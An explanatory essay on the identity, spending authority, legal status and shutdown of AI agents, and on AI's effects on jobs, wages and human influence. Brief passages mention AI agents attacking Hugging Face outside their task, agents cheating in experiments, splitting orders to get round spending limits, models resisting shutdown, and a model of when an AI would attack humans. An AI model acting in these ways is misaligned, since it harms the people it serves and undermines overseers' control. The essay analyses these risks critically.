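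Existing login systems are also poorly suited to AI agents. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth 2.0 was designed for a person who is present to give consent and for one program dealing directly with one service. Companies that use it unchanged often let the agent reuse a person's own token, so the service can't tell the agent from the person, or give the agent a credential that grants far too much access. It is safer to keep the real credentials in a vault and give the agent only a reference to them, because a stolen reference is useless once the owner cancels it. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) reports that a breach at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million agent tokens.

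Methods for agents to make payments are more developed than methods for proving their authority. Ruan describes x402, a protocol for small payments between agents whose backers include Coinbase, Google, Visa and Stripe. But a payment proves only that money moved, not that the buyer, such as a hotel ordering sheets, wanted the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, is meant to fill this gap by attaching signed "mandates" that record what the user asked for.

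Even a signed $3,000 limit can fail if each supplier checks it separately. Suppose the agent, or four copies of it, orders $2,880 worth of sheets from each of four suppliers. Every supplier sees a valid token and an order below the limit, but the hotel again owes $11,520. Someone, probably the hotel's bank or card company, has to keep a running total across suppliers.

Delegation from one agent to another makes this worse. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, forbids an agent from passing on more permission than it has. This is a good rule, but an agent with a $3,000 limit could still give $3,000 limits to two helpers, who could spend $6,000 between them. According to *AI Identity*, in April 2026 no standard ready for everyday use let every service along a chain of several agents verify that permission traced back to the original person.

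When prevention fails, a rollback can sometimes undo the action. A bank can reverse a payment, for example, but 240 embroidered hotel names are hard to unpick. Chan and colleagues worry that easy rollbacks would make users and developers careless, since someone else would bear the cost of their mistakes. They suggest charging for the protection, as insurers do.

### Four legal positions

These systems provide evidence about what an agent did and who authorised it. Lawmakers still have to decide what kind of thing the agent is. They have roughly four options, which would treat the linen debt differently:

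| Legal position | Who owes the supplier | What the supplier can collect |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The hotel, or possibly the developer if the software was defective | Their assets |
| Agent in the legal sense | The hotel if the agent had actual or apparent authority; otherwise the agent | The hotel's assets, or nothing |
| Limited entity | The entity | Whatever money or insurance it has |
| Full legal person | The AI system | Its property and future earnings |

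Current law mostly treats AI as a tool. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a passenger. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Similarly, Andon Labs signed the lease for its AI-run shop because the agent that manages it couldn't.

Holding people and companies liable for harm caused by AI gives victims someone to sue and gives those who build and use AI a reason to be careful. Some lawmakers have strengthened this liability. California passed a law in 2025 that bars the defense that an AI system acted autonomously. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly include software.

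Liability is difficult to assign because an agent can do harm even when nobody was careless. Yang and Zhai think that people who hand over a decision accept accountability for it, like a car owner who lets software drive. That is fair to the supplier, who had no say in choosing the agent, but a small hotel can't inspect a model with billions of weights. The developer can test the model but doesn't know the hotel's budget. It would be reasonable to hold the hotel responsible for the authority it grants and the developer responsible for faults it was better placed to find.

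The proposed SAFE AI Act in the American Congress would put more of the burden on developers by making them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This would suit cases like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which was unrelated to the agents' task. It is less clear whether the clause would cover a clumsy version of an order that the hotel did want. The bill is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

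Treating the system as a legal agent would let courts use rules they know well. Those rules distinguish an order within Priya's authority from one beyond it, and they protect suppliers who can't investigate every buyer. But they are designed for agents who are people. Priya can consent to the job, owes the hotel loyalty and may have to compensate a supplier herself if she claims authority she doesn't have. Software has no money to pay compensation. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Courts could apply only the rules on authority to AI, which would resolve most of the linen dispute while still treating AI as a tool.

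A limited entity would have just enough legal standing for a particular purpose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, makes the best case for this option. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems. Lawmakers can grant some of these without the others. A company can own property but can't vote, and in maritime law a creditor can sue a ship. An AI agent could likewise have a fund from which injured people could collect, without anyone deciding whether the agent is conscious. That would be especially useful if the agent was still doing business after its owner had disappeared.

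Owners might use such entities to avoid paying their debts. If the hotel set up its purchasing agent as an entity with $500, the supplier could recover about 4 per cent of what it was owed. Lawmakers could require insurance. If one order in 1,000 caused an average loss of $8,000, the expected cost would be only $8 per order. However, insurers rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time, and a single fault in a popular model could affect thousands of hotels overnight. A safer rule would let creditors claim against the agent's fund in addition to the owner's assets.

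Full legal personhood would go much further. A full person can own property, make contracts and sue, and usually has a right not to be destroyed. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that sufficiently capable AI systems with goals of their own should have some of these rights, namely to hold property, make contracts and bring claims for damage. Their main reason is human safety. A system that expects people to switch it off or take whatever it produces has little to lose by attacking them, whereas one that can profit from trade has a reason to stay peaceful.

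A simple version of the argument compares the two options. Suppose a system gains v from each year of trade, trade has a chance c of continuing each year, and an attack would gain it G with probability p. It prefers peace if

$$\frac{v}{1-c} > pG$$

Suppose that, for an AI system with enforceable rights, continued trade with humans is worth 50, a successful attack is worth 100 and a failed attack is worth nothing. If an attack has a 40 per cent chance of success, attacking is worth 40, so the system keeps trading. Without enforceable rights, trade might be worth close to nothing, and the system would attack. But at a 60 per cent chance of success, attacking is worth 60 and the rights no longer prevent it. On these assumptions, rights help most when a system is dangerous but not confident of winning. They may also increase its power, since a system that never dies could accumulate a great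 deal of property.

Copying AI systems complicates rights as well as identity. If each copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could win an election. Punishment would also need rethinking. A fine might influence a system that values money, but prison would do little to deter one whose owner can restore it from a backup. Yang and Zhai suggest resetting the goals of systems that criminals have built, so that people can keep the hardware, though doing this to a person would be a far stranger punishment than prison.

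The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024. These bans keep responsibility with humans by stopping companies from shifting blame onto an AI "person" with no money. But a blanket ban makes it harder to create a limited entity whose only purpose is to pay claims. Current agents can work under a hotel's name and budget, so treating them as tools and keeping better records seems good enough. The case for a limited entity will get stronger if agents begin to operate for long periods without an identifiable owner.

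### Human command and shutdown

The hotel's manager can cancel an AI agent's token, just as a principal can withdraw a human agent's authority. Cancelling the token should stop suppliers from accepting new orders, but the AI agent keeps running and may have other tokens, so the hotel also needs a way to stop the agent itself.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a set of rules for its own AI models. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that the draft bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and task completion, and requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. If the hotel's agent couldn't find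 enough sheets for $3,000, it would have to report this instead of splitting a larger order among four suppliers.

The term "human control" doesn't specify which human is in control. The night porter may not have the authority to stop a purchase, and a thief with the manager's password certainly doesn't. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has since said that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. The agent can follow that rule only if it can tell who is authorised, so shutdown depends on the same identity and delegation records as spending. A sudden stop can also do damage, for example if the agent has paid for the sheets but hasn't given the supplier an address. A well-designed agent would leave a record of unfinished tasks for whoever takes over.

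Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calls the code a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), but it has no courts to enforce it as a national constitution does. Microsoft hadn't used the draft in training when it came out. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the company means it to guide development from 2027. Models may not follow a written rule, as the cheating agents in Vaid's experiments showed, so Microsoft would have to test whether its models stop when they are close to finishing a task.

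An employer can dismiss a human employee but can't delete her or rewrite her goals. A system governed by Microsoft's code could do her whole job and still have to accept shutdown at any moment. That requirement conflicts with full legal personhood, but not necessarily with a more limited legal status, since courts can already dissolve companies.

### Does it matter how people treat the agent?

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Legal personhood is a separate question, since the law grants it to companies, which can't feel pain, but not to dogs, which can. Deciding who must pay for something an AI agent ordered therefore doesn't settle whether it could be wrong to torment the agent.

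In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, which took effect the following month. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the ban applies only in extreme cases. It doesn't cover a hotel guest who swears at a booking agent out of frustration, a novelist writing a dark scene, or a researcher running a test. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. The ban is a condition the company sets for its customers, so it gives the models no legal rights.

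Suleyman objects that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He also considers protecting their welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). He argues that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control. A model that had learned to value its own survival might well resist shutdown, even if it felt nothing.

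This is a serious objection to some kinds of training, but a weaker one to Anthropic's ban. A company can tell its customers not to be cruel without training its models to defend themselves, although future models may learn about the policy from news stories in their training data. If Suleyman is right that models can't suffer, the ban still does very little harm, because few people have a good reason for sustained and needless cruelty. A right to refuse shutdown would do much more harm. Even if a model had interests, its developer could often stop it and keep its weights, which is much less drastic than killing a person because someone can start the model again.

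## Substituting for human workers or working alongside them

An employer can give a person's work to an AI agent without settling the agent's moral or legal status. Whether that person then loses their job depends largely on what else the job involves. Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks, and AI can take over some of them, speed up others and create new ones.

Suppose an accountant spends 20 hours a week entering figures, 12 checking them and 8 talking to clients. An AI agent takes over the data entry and halves the checking time, but the accountant now spends 4 hours a week correcting the agent's mistakes. The same clients now take up

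$$0 + 6 + 8 + 4 = 18 \text{ hours}$$

The firm could keep fewer than half its accountants or serve more than twice as many clients. If it cuts its prices and attracts enough new clients, it might even hire more accountants. Employment therefore depends both on which tasks AI can do and on how much more people buy when prices fall.

Technology also creates new jobs, such as writing instructions for AI systems. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that these jobs recombine small tasks that people could already do, like deciding what one wants, writing a request and judging the answer. An AI system that could do every small task could also do the new jobs, whereas a tractor couldn't take the factory jobs that opened up as farm work disappeared. New jobs would therefore protect workers less against a human-equivalent system than they did against earlier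 machines.

### The slowest part of the job

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 90 of them ten times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 9, but the other 10 stay the same, so the project now takes 19 hours. If AI speeds up the 90 hours by a factor of s, the overall gain is

$$\frac{100}{90/s + 10}$$

This is about 5.3 when s is 10, and it can never exceed 10, however fast the AI gets, because the ten slow hours remain. Cutting those hours to five would help as much as making the AI more than twice as fast. A human-equivalent system could do that work too, which would remove the limit, so the last tenth of a job can matter more than the first nine tenths.

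Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for bottlenecks in software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting everything from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

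| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes | 2.8 |
| Changes proposed to a project | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Finished releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so one is a poor substitute for the other. In a simple model with this elasticity and equal weights on code and human effort, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent.

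Part of the drop may be because AI tools can produce long-winded code, so 17 times as many lines isn't 17 times as much work. Customers haven't clearly benefited either. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps didn't. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the results could be better.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they got accepted. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, reaching the target in the tenth month.

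AI use doesn't explain all of that increase. He et al. compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate was a gain of 46 per cent. Heavy users gained a lot and light users gained nothing, but this may be partly because productive developers choose to use AI more. The pull requests got longer, which is evidence that developers weren't simply splitting their work to hit the target.

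With all this code to review, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, so the company moved much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The proportion that developers later reversed stayed flat. A company can therefore relieve a bottleneck by giving that work to AI, though a low reversal rate is only weak evidence that the code is good.

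### Two heads are sometimes worse

Working alongside AI seems as if it should beat working without it, but the experimental record is mixed. Margondai and colleagues report that people and AI systems together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Suppose an AI system gets 90 per cent of diagnoses right and a doctor gets 80 per cent. If the doctor overrules the system on a fifth of patients, chosen no better than at random, the team gets

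$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 80\% = 88\%$$

To improve on the system, the doctor has to know when it is likely to be wrong. Most of the experiments used simpler systems than current language models, so the results may not apply to those models. They are still a reason to test the human and the system together instead of assuming that a human supervisor makes the system safer.

Relying on AI may also weaken the supervisor's skills. In one study that Margondai and colleagues discuss, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before AI assistance became routine. Afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4 per cent in the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study included only 19 doctors, and the patients in the two periods differed, so the drop may not reflect a loss of skill.

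### Young workers and the wider economy

The clearest sign of substitution so far is among young Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Relative to the less exposed group, employment was therefore at

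$$\frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 81\%$$

of the level it would have reached by keeping pace, which is the 19 per cent gap in the study's headline result. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps workers. Young workers also did worse in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers did better in jobs that rely on practice, which fits the argument that long experience is hard to put into notes or training data. Hiring fewer beginners therefore creates a problem for employers, because their future experienced staff can only come from people who are beginners now.

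Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that nobody can yet say definitively whether AI is causing the employment gap for young workers. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology companies. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap.

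The pattern is probably an early warning that AI is replacing some entry-level work, but not a measure of how much.

Studies of programmers differ on who benefits from AI. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research in which AI had raised productivity by 3.6 per cent by the end of 2024, with all of the gain going to experienced programmers. Beginners used AI for more of their code but hardly benefited. A study of newer tools by He and colleagues found similar gains at most levels of seniority.

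Effects on the whole economy are harder to see. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on employment and productivity seem small so far. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) presents a more optimistic view, that the economy is on a "J-curve", in which productivity suffers while companies reorganise around a new technology and then climbs. Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

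The boom in building data centres has a separate effect on the economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that construction and equipment had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because the country imports most of the equipment. Adding the rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6 per cent. The simulation covers spending but not any productivity gains from using AI, which Furman calls "debatable and not large", so its small estimates are weak evidence about how much human work AI can do.

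### If AI can do every task

Whether wages would rise or fall in an economy with AGI depends mainly on how fast automation spreads compared with investment, whether some valuable work stays with people, what it costs to run the AI, and whether people and AI compete for other scarce resources.

Korinek and Suh model the contest between automation and investment. Automation pushes wages down by letting machines do what people did. It also makes the economy more productive and encourages investment, and the extra machines make the remaining human work more valuable. They simulate four scenarios:

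| Scenario | Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | They collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

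Wages can collapse before AI can do every task. The model starts with 61 per cent of tasks automated and 4.6 units of machinery for each unit of labour, where one unit of either does the same amount of work on an automated task. Labour is scarce at first, because there is less of it per human task than there is machinery per automated task. If automation spread to 82 per cent of tasks with no new investment, the two ratios would be equal. People would then compete with machines for the same tasks at the same pay, and the wage would be 64 per cent lower than at the start. With enough new machinery, wages could keep rising as long as some essential tasks still needed people.

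Some people expect comparative advantage to protect wages even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 20 reports or answer 40 letters in an hour, while Tom can write 1 report or answer 10 letters. The system is 20 times as fast as Tom at reports but only 4 times as fast at letters. If Tom answers 10 letters, the system has an extra quarter of an hour to write 5 more reports, so an employer gains by giving him the letters.

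This guarantees that Tom can do something useful, but not that he can earn a living. If the system costs $200 an hour to run, his hour of letters is worth up to $50. If the cost falls to $4, his hour is worth at most $1, and he still needs food and housing. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a common comparison between people in such an economy and ants. Ants could in principle do useful jobs for people, but few people would bother to employ them.

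In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who advises Anthropic, builds a theory of wages on this idea. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do all work and that computing power keeps growing. AI then takes over all "bottleneck" work, meaning work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy. People may keep some "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or live performance. Either way, nobody earns more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them.

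In this model, wages stop rising while the economy keeps growing, so workers' share of income approaches zero. Wages themselves stay above zero because computing power always has other valuable uses. The decline in workers' share could take a long time. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computers can perform about as many calculations as 1,000 to 100,000 human brains. Computing capacity would have to grow enormously to outweigh billions of people, unless AI needs far less computation than a brain.

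Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because they could otherwise set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh, in whose model workers can lose most of their pay. But Restrepo's main model has only labour and computing power, so workers lose nothing by moving to the zone. Korinek and Suh's workers also need machinery, and with the numbers Korinek and Suh use, the return on machinery roughly triples as wages collapse. People in the zone would have to pay that higher price or do without. Restrepo accepts that the argument about wages fails if the zone has to compete with AI for scarce resources, although he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

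Korinek and Suh's version seems more realistic, because nearly everyone works with land, buildings or equipment that somebody else could use. Wages also depend on whether AI keeps getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold each year. At that rate, the ceiling on Tom's pay would drop from $50 an hour to about $3 in two years. In Restrepo's model, wages stop falling only because he assumes that the computing each task needs eventually levels off.

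Society could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there were enough of these jobs, human labour would stay scarce and wages could keep growing. Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer the human touch if machines gave much better service, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman AI doctor. Probably few would, but people still pay to watch human chess players even though software on a phone can beat them.

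### How quickly employers will use it

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from a few per cent over a decade to explosive growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) attributes most of the difference to whether forecasters expect AGI. The lower forecasts also assume that companies adopt AI slowly. Therefore, people who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about when it will change the economy.

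In November 2026, the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly. But a hospital with an excellent diagnostic system still has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. In testimony to the United States Senate, Rinehart (2026) draws the same lesson from the electrification of factories.

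Others expect a capable enough agent to avoid most of this delay by fitting into a job as it is. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted "drop-in remote workers". Such a system would join a company's chat, read its documents and use its software as a new employee does, so the company wouldn't need to redesign anything first. GPT-6 Astra can work through an ordinary screen, which makes this more plausible. But current agents have trouble learning on the job and noticing their own mistakes, so employers still have to arrange the work around them.

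The company that He and colleagues studied provides evidence for both sides. Even with unlimited access to AI tools and an order from its leaders, it took ten months to reach its target. But that is very fast compared with the decades that factories took to benefit fully from electricity. The gain was 44 per cent in newer collections of code and only about 12 per cent in older ones, which suggests that young companies may adopt AI much faster than established ones. If so, competition could speed up the change even where old companies can't reorganise.

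New models provide a natural test, because many companies can start using them on the same day. If gains depend mainly on the models' ability, finished output should jump soon after a release, even at companies that have changed nothing else. If they depend mainly on how companies organise work, output should rise slowly and mostly at companies that have redesigned their work. He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users after three model releases, but by the last one only 36 developers were still working without AI, too few for a precise comparison. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects on coding did follow major model launches. Coding is only an early stage of production, so a better test would track released products, completed audits or treated patients.

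### Losing influence without a takeover

Work gives people bargaining power as well as income, which is why Brynjolfsson worried about the Turing trap. Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this worry from employers to the whole of society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. The argument depends on these premises:

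1. Governments, companies and other institutions serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things.
2. As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at these roles, competition will push institutions to use AI instead, including for making decisions.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people can no longer put pressure on them by striking or refusing orders.
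4. Votes, laws and property rights won't make up for this, because those who gain economic power can use it to change the rules and shape public opinion.
5. Each step will seem sensible to whoever takes it, so people may not act until they have too little influence left to reverse the process.

The first premise is partly right. Governments that rely on oil revenue need less from their citizens, and many of them are undemocratic. But Norway has plenty of oil and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found any. Pensioners also have a lot of political influence without working. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, many of whom are their children. There has not yet been a democracy in which almost everyone is economically unnecessary.

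Another objection is that AI systems would still have human owners. If the systems did what their owners wanted, people would remain in control, though perhaps very few of them. This is a good reply to the claim that all humans would lose influence, but most people still could. Competition could also push owners to hand over more decisions than they would like, since a company whose directors must approve each decision may lose to one without that requirement.

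The fourth premise seems the weakest. People can see the danger coming and pass laws while they still have influence. AI might even help by giving ordinary citizens advice that only large organisations can afford now. That would require AI advisers that act in their users' interests, and enough agreement between countries that none fears falling behind by keeping people in charge.

Most proposed remedies involve spreading the income from AI. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) suggests a universal basic income, public or cooperative ownership of AGI, and higher taxes on AGI capital. Its model is a poor argument for these policies because it assumes the steep fall in wages it is supposed to explain. Restrepo's model is a better argument for similar policies. If most income goes to the owners of computing power, governments could tax that income,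 or treat computing power as a public resource and share out the returns.

People could have an income without having influence, however. A government that didn't need its citizens could cut their basic income, and they could do little to stop it. Shares in AI companies might be harder to take away, especially if they came with votes, but shareholders would still depend on courts to enforce their rights. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also want researchers to measure how much influence people have over important institutions, and governments to limit how much of it passes to AI. Reserving some jobs for people could help too. A rule that judges, legislators and military commanders must be human would protect few people's wages, but it would keep institutions dependent on people who can refuse to cooperate.
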